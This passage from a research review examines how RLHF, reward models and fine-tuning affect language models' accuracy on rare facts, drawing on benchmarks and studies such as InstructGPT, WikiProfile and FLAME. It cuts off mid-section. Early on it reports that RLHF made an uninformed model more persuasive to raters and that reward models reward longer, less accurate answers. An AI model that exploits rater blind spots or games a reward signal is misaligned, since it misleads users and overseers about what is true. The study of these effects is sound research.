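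For the reading task, the paper's table of training data lists the question and the two answers as the model's input, but not the passage. It doesn't list the passage as input to the task-specific reward model either. Without the passage, a model can't look up the answer. It can use clues in the wording, which may explain the improvement under a correctness reward, but beyond that it has to guess and invent support. The experiment shows that RLHF can make a poorly informed model more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has the passage. In the programming task, the model had the whole problem, but the reward only simulated a human judge.

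### What reward models add

During reinforcement learning, a reward model replaces the raters and can add its own errors. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The reward models had therefore learned preferences that the labellers broadly shared, including any shared tendency to overlook errors.

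OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. The smaller model had probably encoded fewer rare facts than the model it was scoring, so it may have failed to recognise correct answers that the larger model could give.

Reward models can also learn to favour length. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the text became repetitive. Wen and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a language model trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer answers of lower quality.

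Longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 claims has only a 36% chance. The longer answer may still be more useful, because it contains about 19 true claims instead of about 5. But a rater who doesn't check the claims will notice the extra detail and not the errors.

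Under the odds rule, tuning can amplify such a slight bias. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which makes the exponent 1/β equal to 50. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 51% of the time, and the reward model reproduces this preference exactly, the optimum multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 7.4. Real training may stop well short of that optimum.

Several benchmarks now test how well reward models detect factual errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 475 factual prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model must score the accurate answer highest, so random choice would succeed 25% of the time. Some inaccurate answers contain errors that a model made naturally, and others come from a model instructed to make subtle factual mistakes.

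| Model (mid-2025) | Accuracy on factual prompts |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted to act as a judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge | 67.4% |

These scores are far above chance, so reward models detect more than style. But the scores may overstate how well they detect errors about rare facts. Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer, kept it only if the labels agreed, and spot-checked examples by hand. If an answer gives the wrong birth year for a minor poet and neither model detects the mistake, both may label it accurate. If their labels differ, the answer is dropped. The benchmark therefore favours errors that language models can already detect.

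For its chat section, *RM-Bench* (2024) used GPT-4o to answer prompts that involve world knowledge, then inserted factual errors into copies of the answers. Human annotators verified both versions, which left 183 pairs. Deliberately inserted errors may differ from the ones a model makes when it lacks a fact.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) both evaluate reward models on RewardBench 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* also uses a suite that scores agreement with human preferences separately from the ability to identify correct answers, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

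Even a high score on both wouldn't guarantee good results in training. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF could work much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being trained. They advise against choosing a reward model by benchmark rank alone.

### InstructGPT before and after RLHF

The InstructGPT paper compares the same base model before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF, which few published studies do. Its results on truthfulness are mixed, but the improvements are substantial.

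In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer shouldn't contain outside information, labellers found made-up content in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues reported this as a halving of hallucination. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, also gave a figure for the supervised version, which changes how the halving should be interpreted.

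| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content in tasks with supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, plain question prompt | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| The same, with an instruction to say "I have no comment" when unsure | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

The first row uses the figures from OpenAI's post, where InstructGPT's rate is 17% rather than the paper's 21%. On either figure, InstructGPT made up far less content than GPT-3 but more than twice as much as the supervised version. The improvement therefore came from the demonstrations, and the RLHF stage partly reversed it. The cause isn't clear, but the labellers, whose instructions put helpfulness first, may have preferred fuller answers that went beyond the source. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also observed that conventional tuning often led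 to more false claims.

TruthfulQA, by contrast, provides strong evidence that RLHF can make a model less likely to repeat popular falsehoods. It contains 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Training on demonstrations hardly changed the score of the 175-billion-parameter model with the plain prompt, but RLHF raised it from 27% to 69%.

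The size of the gain depended on the prompt. With an added instruction to research each answer carefully and say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the RLHF version gave answers that were both truthful and informative only 31.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for GPT-3. Its answers were truthful 61% of the time, but about half of those were uninformative.

The TruthfulQA scores in the table are for the paper's main version of InstructGPT, whose training mixed some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. Without the text prediction, RLHF lowered scores on several older benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test whether a model can answer questions about a supplied passage. Adding it reduced the losses, but InstructGPT still did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, even though the same training made it invent less in summaries.

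InstructGPT also tended to answer questions with false premises as if the premises were true. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced a reply that there was no clear answer, followed by several theories attributed to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few such prompts. If so, more examples could fix the behaviour without adding facts about the subjects of the questions.

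In its announcement, OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI argued that the training had limited power to teach new abilities because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. The TruthfulQA gain fits that account. The amount of training is only indirect evidence, though, because even a small dataset can teach a few specific facts.

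### GPT-4 and lost calibration

OpenAI reported a similar gain on misconceptions in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and RLHF then produced a large improvement. OpenAI notes in a footnote that it didn't check whether its RLHF data contained questions from the test.

The two examples in the report illustrate the kind of error this training reduced. GPT-4 correctly said that you can teach an old dog new tricks, despite the common saying. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose the much more famous Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins. Scepticism about proverbs helps a model answer only the first of these questions.

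The gain also came partly from comparisons about facts that OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to create, as described in the system card, its document on the model's risks. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in an answer, rewrote the answer without them, and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times if errors remained. The original and corrected answers then formed a pair for training the reward model. The labels on these pairs depend on GPT-4's ability to find its own errors. OpenAI credits its work on hallucinations with raising accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

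GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models also differed in pretraining.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and calculated how often the options in each group were right. The two figures matched closely before post-training but not afterwards.

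The odds rule shows one way this could happen. Suppose a base model gives its favourite of two options a probability of 60% on a set of questions, and the favourite is right 60% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but has learned that the favourite wins 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.2, tuning raises the favourite's odds from 1.5 to about 11.4, or a probability of 92%, while the model still gets only 60% of the questions right. The report doesn't establish that this happened to GPT-4, and its comparison covers post-training as a whole.

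A model can be better calibrated than its predecessor even if post-training makes its calibration worse than that of its own base model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on US medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This compares two models, so it doesn't contradict the loss of calibration that OpenAI measured within one. On several question sets, chat models of that period were also better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words than when researchers read it from the probabilities of their answers.

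Overconfidence isn't specific to preference rewards. In experiments for *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained jointly on factual accuracy and calibration still gave most of its claims a confidence close to 100%. *DiCal* (2026) proposes a way to correct the confidence of post-trained models without changing their parameters.

### One wrong answer, several possible causes

If a tuned model confidently names the wrong architect for a provincial railway station, the user can't tell from the answer alone what caused the error. Perhaps the base model never encoded the name, and RLHF only trained it to stop hedging. Or perhaps the base model gave the right name in one answer out of five, and the reward model scored a more detailed wrong answer higher.

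Studies of raters measure which errors people accept, and before-and-after comparisons measure how often a model is right. Neither tests whether the model had encoded the fact it got wrong. The reward and missing information can both contribute to an error, as in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the model was rewarded for persuasive arguments about a passage it did not have.

Improvements are also hard to interpret. InstructGPT's higher score on TruthfulQA may mean that RLHF brought out many correct answers that GPT-3 had encoded but seldom gave. It may also mean that the model learned to doubt popular claims in general, which would earn a good score on a test of misconceptions even where the model lacked the details. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the base model for each fact before tuning, with prompts chosen to give it the best chance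 of answering correctly, and then change only the preference data.

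## Tests of whether a rare fact is missing or only hard to recall

Early studies of rare facts generally treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model had never stored the fact. In newer tests, researchers ask for the same fact in several ways or examine the model's internal states. The results suggest that large models store many rare facts they fail to produce. This changes what feedback could achieve, because training can make an answer more likely only if the model sometimes gives it or someone supplies it.

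### Rare facts and training documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched the public training data of several models for documents relevant to trivia questions. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. This measure is rough. The researchers read 300 such documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Accuracy still rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

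Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so questions about obscure subjects do not seem to be harder in themselves. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that having more of these documents makes a model more accurate.

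Larger models did better on rare facts, but the gains were slow. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion.)

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached an even less hopeful conclusion about model size in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality.

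In both studies, models answered questions about rare subjects much more accurately when given a relevant passage, so they could understand the questions. But neither study could show whether a model that failed without the passage had stored the fact, because a model that has stored Dante's birthplace but can't produce it gets the same score as one that never learned it.

### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to test whether a model is missing a fact or only has trouble recalling it. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

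| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The opening of the band's Wikipedia page, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Question with context | 1 | The same passage, followed by a question about the bassist's name |
| Direct question | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? |
| Reverse question | 2 | Which band did Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
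| Multiple choice | 4 | Each direct and reverse question with four options |

Thirteen models each answered every question eight times, both with and without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer). A grading model marked the answers. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two questions that include the passage, and as known only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The encoding test doesn't allow thinking, because thinking could let a model work out an answer it had not stored.

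The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them, and even with thinking 11 to 12% remained out of reach. Rare facts, which the benchmark takes from the least-viewed fifth of its Wikipedia pages, were nearly as likely to be encoded as popular ones but much harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues report that the recall gap often exceeds 25 points in leading models. It was slightly smaller for Gemini 3 Pro:

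| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose all the questions were equally hard, and a model had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Results for questions about the same fact are probably far from independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but the size of the gap still depends on how strict the researchers made each standard.

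The results with thinking are better evidence that models have stored facts they fail to recall. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and only 5 to 20% of those that were not encoded. This difference is expected if thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored. Facts that fail the encoding test may also be harder in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

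The older explanation, that models get facts wrong because they never stored them, still holds for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, greater size mainly helped the models store facts. The version with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the one with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors as the models grew. At their peak, they affected 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking.

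WikiProfile covers only facts that are likely to appear in training data. The facts come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages. Developers tend to prioritize Wikipedia, and other websites copy it, so even its least-viewed page is much better covered than an obituary in a local newspaper or a letter in a private archive. A 95% encoding rate on Wikipedia does not show that a model has stored facts from sources like these, and the singleton bound still predicts errors on facts that appear only once.

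### Reverse questions

A model that can say where Oasis played its first gig may still fail to name the band whose first gig was at the Boardwalk. This is an example of the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact about fictitious people, such as the director of a film or the composer of a piece of music.

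When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, the model never recovered the name from the description, and it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. The paraphrases always kept the original order, so they didn't help the model recall the fact in reverse.

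The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Cruise when asked for her son. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when the researchers reversed the questions it had answered correctly, it named the child only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues also tested the base versions of Llama 1, which had no RLHF. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so the reversal curse can occur without preference tuning.

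Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few words and names occur very often and most occur rarely. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order in the whole training set. They improved performance on reversed questions by training the model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

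Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. When GPT-5 answered without thinking first, it recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble generating the answer in the reverse direction.

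Multiple choice doesn't quite prove this. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, which uses the association in the order it learned. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out. For example, the reverse question about Love and Money offers Friends Again as an answer, although the question itself says three members had left Friends Again to form the new band.

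*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller hint, giving the model only the first token of the right answer and leaving it to produce the rest. As a control, the paper also tests the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally probable in advance. The control is necessary because the start of a name narrows the possibilities even for a model that is guessing.

Thinking helped most with reverse questions, raising GPT-5's recall by 19 points, compared with 12 on direct questions, and reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones. Asking a question more politely or more simply is therefore unlikely to bring out a fact that the model can't recall.

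### Facts stored in a form that questions do not reach

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text a model like GPT-5 was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details in a fixed order, including date and city of birth, university and employer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data included biographies of this second half, but no questions about them.

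When each person had only one biography, the models learned the text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, they also answered nearly every question about the first half of the people. But they answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. Changing how often a fact appeared, and in what form, made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on people not in the fine-tuning questions |
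|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. One fictional person, Anya Briar Forger, has a biography that gives her date of birth, home town, university and subject before her employer. In a model trained on a single biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the details before it rather than to the person's name, so a question that gives only the name doesn't bring out the answer. After training on five varied biographies per person,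 a probe could identify almost every detail as soon as the model had read the name.

The one detail the single-biography model could sometimes recall was the date of birth, with 33% accuracy. It always came directly after the name.

Neither larger models, with up to 682 million parameters, nor more training, with up to 1,350 passes through the biographies, solved the problem. However, adding questions about half of the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Including varied biographies of some people also improved recall for people with only one. This is encouraging for rare facts in real training data, because a model may learn from much-discussed people how to store details about obscure ones.

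These experiments show that a model can pass an encoding test for a fact and still be unable to answer questions about it after further training. A single-biography model could complete Anya's biography, a test similar to completing a Wikipedia passage in WikiProfile, but fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 other people did not enable it to name her employer. However, the models were far smaller than current ones, and the researchers fine-tuned them to answer immediately, without thinking first, and did not try reinforcement learning.

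Storage space probably isn't the main obstacle. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about two bits of factual information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Kandpal and colleagues' much larger figure, a quintillion parameters, was a projection for models trained on most of their text only about once. Such models can fail to learn a fact from a single mention even when they have room to store it.

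### What tuning changes inside a model

If preference tuning erased or moved stored facts, comparing a base model with its tuned version should reveal it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using causal tracing, which copies parts of a computation from one run of the model into another to find which parts affect the answer.

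The researchers gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and asked whether it was true. They saved the internal state, a list of numbers, that each layer of the network computed for each token. They then ran a false statement of the same length, with Seattle in place of Paris, and ran it again with the state at one layer and one token replaced by the saved state from the true statement. If the replacement shifted the model's answer towards "true", the state at that layer and token carried information that affected the answer. The researchers repeated the test at every layer and token to map where the relevant information was.

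For the Llama models, the maps before and after tuning correlated at 0.979 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which may have made the maps look more alike. When they copied states between the models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning therefore kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

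Du and colleagues also looked for a "truthfulness direction", the average difference between a model's internal states for true and false statements, and found that tuning barely changed it. On six sets of statements, replacing the tuned Llama models' own direction with the base model's changed a classifier's accuracy by less than four percentage points.

The corresponding direction for refusing harmful requests did change. Removing the tuned model's refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

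These results fit the view that tuning changes how a model behaves more than what it has stored. They are weak evidence about rare facts, though, because the statements covered simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The maps show where a model processes a type of fact, but not whether it has stored a particular one. The tuned models had also been through several stages of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

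### Answers a model can recognise but not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested directly whether models store more facts than they express. They asked three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

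K = share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one gets the higher score

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of saying "True" when asked to check it. It can also come from a probe of the model's internal states. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on outputs, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge. The probe gave a higher K for all three models and all four types of question, by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

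One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. When asked to check possible answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

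For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not generated a correct answer in 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning usually samples far fewer answers per question, so it would be very unlikely to find and reward the correct answer to one of these questions. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32% when the correct answer was added to the samples that lacked it.

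A probe may pick up clues other than the fact itself. The researchers trained it with the model's most likely answers as the correct examples and answers sampled more randomly as the incorrect ones, so it may partly have learned to tell likely answers from random ones. They did use different facts for training and testing. The study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning had hidden any of this knowledge or the models had never been able to express it.

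### How thinking helps recall

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps with a question like where Oasis first played, even though it requires no calculation. Thinking might produce more varied answers, one of which happens to be right. It might let the model make an educated guess, for example because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a well-known club there for new bands. Or it might bring up details about the band's early history that help the model recall the venue. More varied answers can't be the main explanation, because models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently across repeated attempts.

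Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They took 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in one case. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that thinking mainly improved recall.

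Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of short factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Writing the phrase once helped less, and repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

The rest came from recalling related facts. Without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it that list with the answer removed. Meaningless text of similar length did not help. Across the full sets of questions, such lists produced most of the improvement that thinking did.

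This suggests a way around the problem that Allen-Zhu and Li found. A model that has linked Anya's employer to the earlier details of her biography might be able to write out the biography first and then find the answer in it. Their models had no opportunity to do this.

Recalling facts in this way also introduces errors. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions could produce both false statements and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash used web search to check the facts, so this doesn't show that it could select the same attempts from memory.

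### What a "representational gap" can mean

People sometimes blame errors on rare facts on a "representational gap". This could mean that the model has not encoded the fact at all, as with the head teacher's surname in an unscanned parish register, or that it has encoded the fact in a form that it doesn't recall when asked ordinary questions, as with Anya's employer.

If the model has no trace of the surname, more thinking can produce only a guess, and someone has to supply the information. If the model has encoded the fact, how much later training can help depends on how the fact is stored. Fine-tuning on questions failed almost completely for the single-biography models, but thinking corrects about half of the strongest models' recall failures on WikiProfile. Current models may not make full use of thinking to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access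 in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't do their best thinking for recall by default, and that rewarding correct answers can improve it.

A preference signal could encourage the same kind of thinking, but only if raters or the reward model favour the correct answers it produces. The reward model may also have trouble recalling a fact that the model has encoded but rarely recalls. If it is built on a similar language model and scores answers without thinking, it may score "BMW" higher than the correct maker of the Volvo B58, even if it has encoded the right answer.

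## Training experiments on rare facts

Several groups have tested whether further training can help a model recall rare facts by training copies of the same model in different ways and asking each copy the same questions. Most of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Models this small encode fewer facts than leading models, so the experiments may understate what training could recover in a leading model.

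### Preferring answers with unfamiliar facts

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on accurate examples makes it more accurate, using Llama 2 7B and short biographies. The researchers had the model write biographies of 500 people with the help of retrieved documents, which made its writing much more accurate, and trained copies of the model on these biographies. They then asked each copy to write about a separate set of 183 people without documents. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a text's separate claims that a reference source supports.

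| Training | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieved documents when writing | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, on the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, on the model's own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
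| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Using DPO to train the model to prefer biographies written with documents cut the score to 23.5, although the preferred answers were more accurate than the rejected ones. When the model wrote both answers in each pair on its own, DPO raised the score slightly, to 41.6.

Lin and colleagues conclude that training on facts a model doesn't know encourages it to make claims it can't support. The counts fit this explanation. The worst copy made about 13 more false claims per biography than the base model, while its correct claims fell by fewer than two, so it was mostly adding claims. For example, if the preferred biographies usually name a footballer's first club and the rejected ones don't, the model can learn to name a first club without learning which club a different footballer joined.

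However, the biographies written with documents may also have differed in style or level of detail, and DPO could have learned those differences instead of accuracy. The more successful version used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to measure the result, which favours that version even though the test used biographies of different people.

### Factual training for a general assistant

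Lin and colleagues then built a method for ordinary assistant training, where some requests call for facts, such as a history of coffee, and others don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, they replaced human-written demonstrations with the base model's own answers. They also added preference pairs chosen for accuracy, using a system that checked each claim against retrieved text. The table shows the results for biographies written by Llama 2 70B.

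| Version | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with example biographies in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After human-written demonstrations | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After human-written demonstrations and ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Meta's released chat model | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than the standard recipe and followed instructions about equally well. Most of that gain came from the supervised stage. Changing the demonstrations while keeping ordinary DPO raised the score from 42.3 to 46.3, and the accuracy pairs added the remaining 1.6 points.

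Even so, the base model scored higher than any of the tuned versions. It wrote less, and a smaller share of what it wrote was false. FLAME also seems to work partly by limiting detail on obscure subjects. When asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained with the standard recipe gave a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model gave a shorter one. The type of training made no significant difference on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, so there is little sign that FLAME improved the model's knowledge of facts.

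*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that because removing false statements usually shortens an answer, DPO on accuracy pairs can teach a model a related shortcut of writing much less. To prevent this, the paper uses pairs of similar length.

### How new facts disturb old ones

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning.

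To find out what a model already knew, the researchers asked it each question 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was always wrong. They then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the questions, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. A copy trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning in general. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

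Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model was running out of capacity or learning to answer every question, even without the relevant fact. They taught it which countries various made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither explanation easily accounts for the difference. In a test with 10,000 new facts that also included names mixing real syllables with code, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

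Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each name to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then makes "Greece" a stronger answer for Milan too:

change in Milan's score for "Greece" = size of the update × overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan

After M new facts, the typical disturbance to an old fact grows roughly with

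√(M × average squared overlap)

A hundred times as many new facts would disturb old ones about ten times as much, unless the overlap is close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues intend this estimate to show which conditions cause more forgetting, not to calculate how much.

They removed most of the damage with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the facts, with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. A penalty on changes to the parameters did not help. Updating only the attention layers, which carry information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

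The benefit carried over to ordinary instructions. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. The penalty is similar to the drift term in RLHF, so preference tuning with a strong drift term might cause less of this forgetting, though the experiment did not test that. Interference probably explains little of the increase in false claims in the FLAME pilot, because that model lost few correct claims.

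### Preference pairs against correctness rewards

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether training can improve recall of facts that it does not teach. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions without thinking first. They removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, so any improvement on the test had to come from what the model had learned before this training, or from better guessing.

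They compared four kinds of training:

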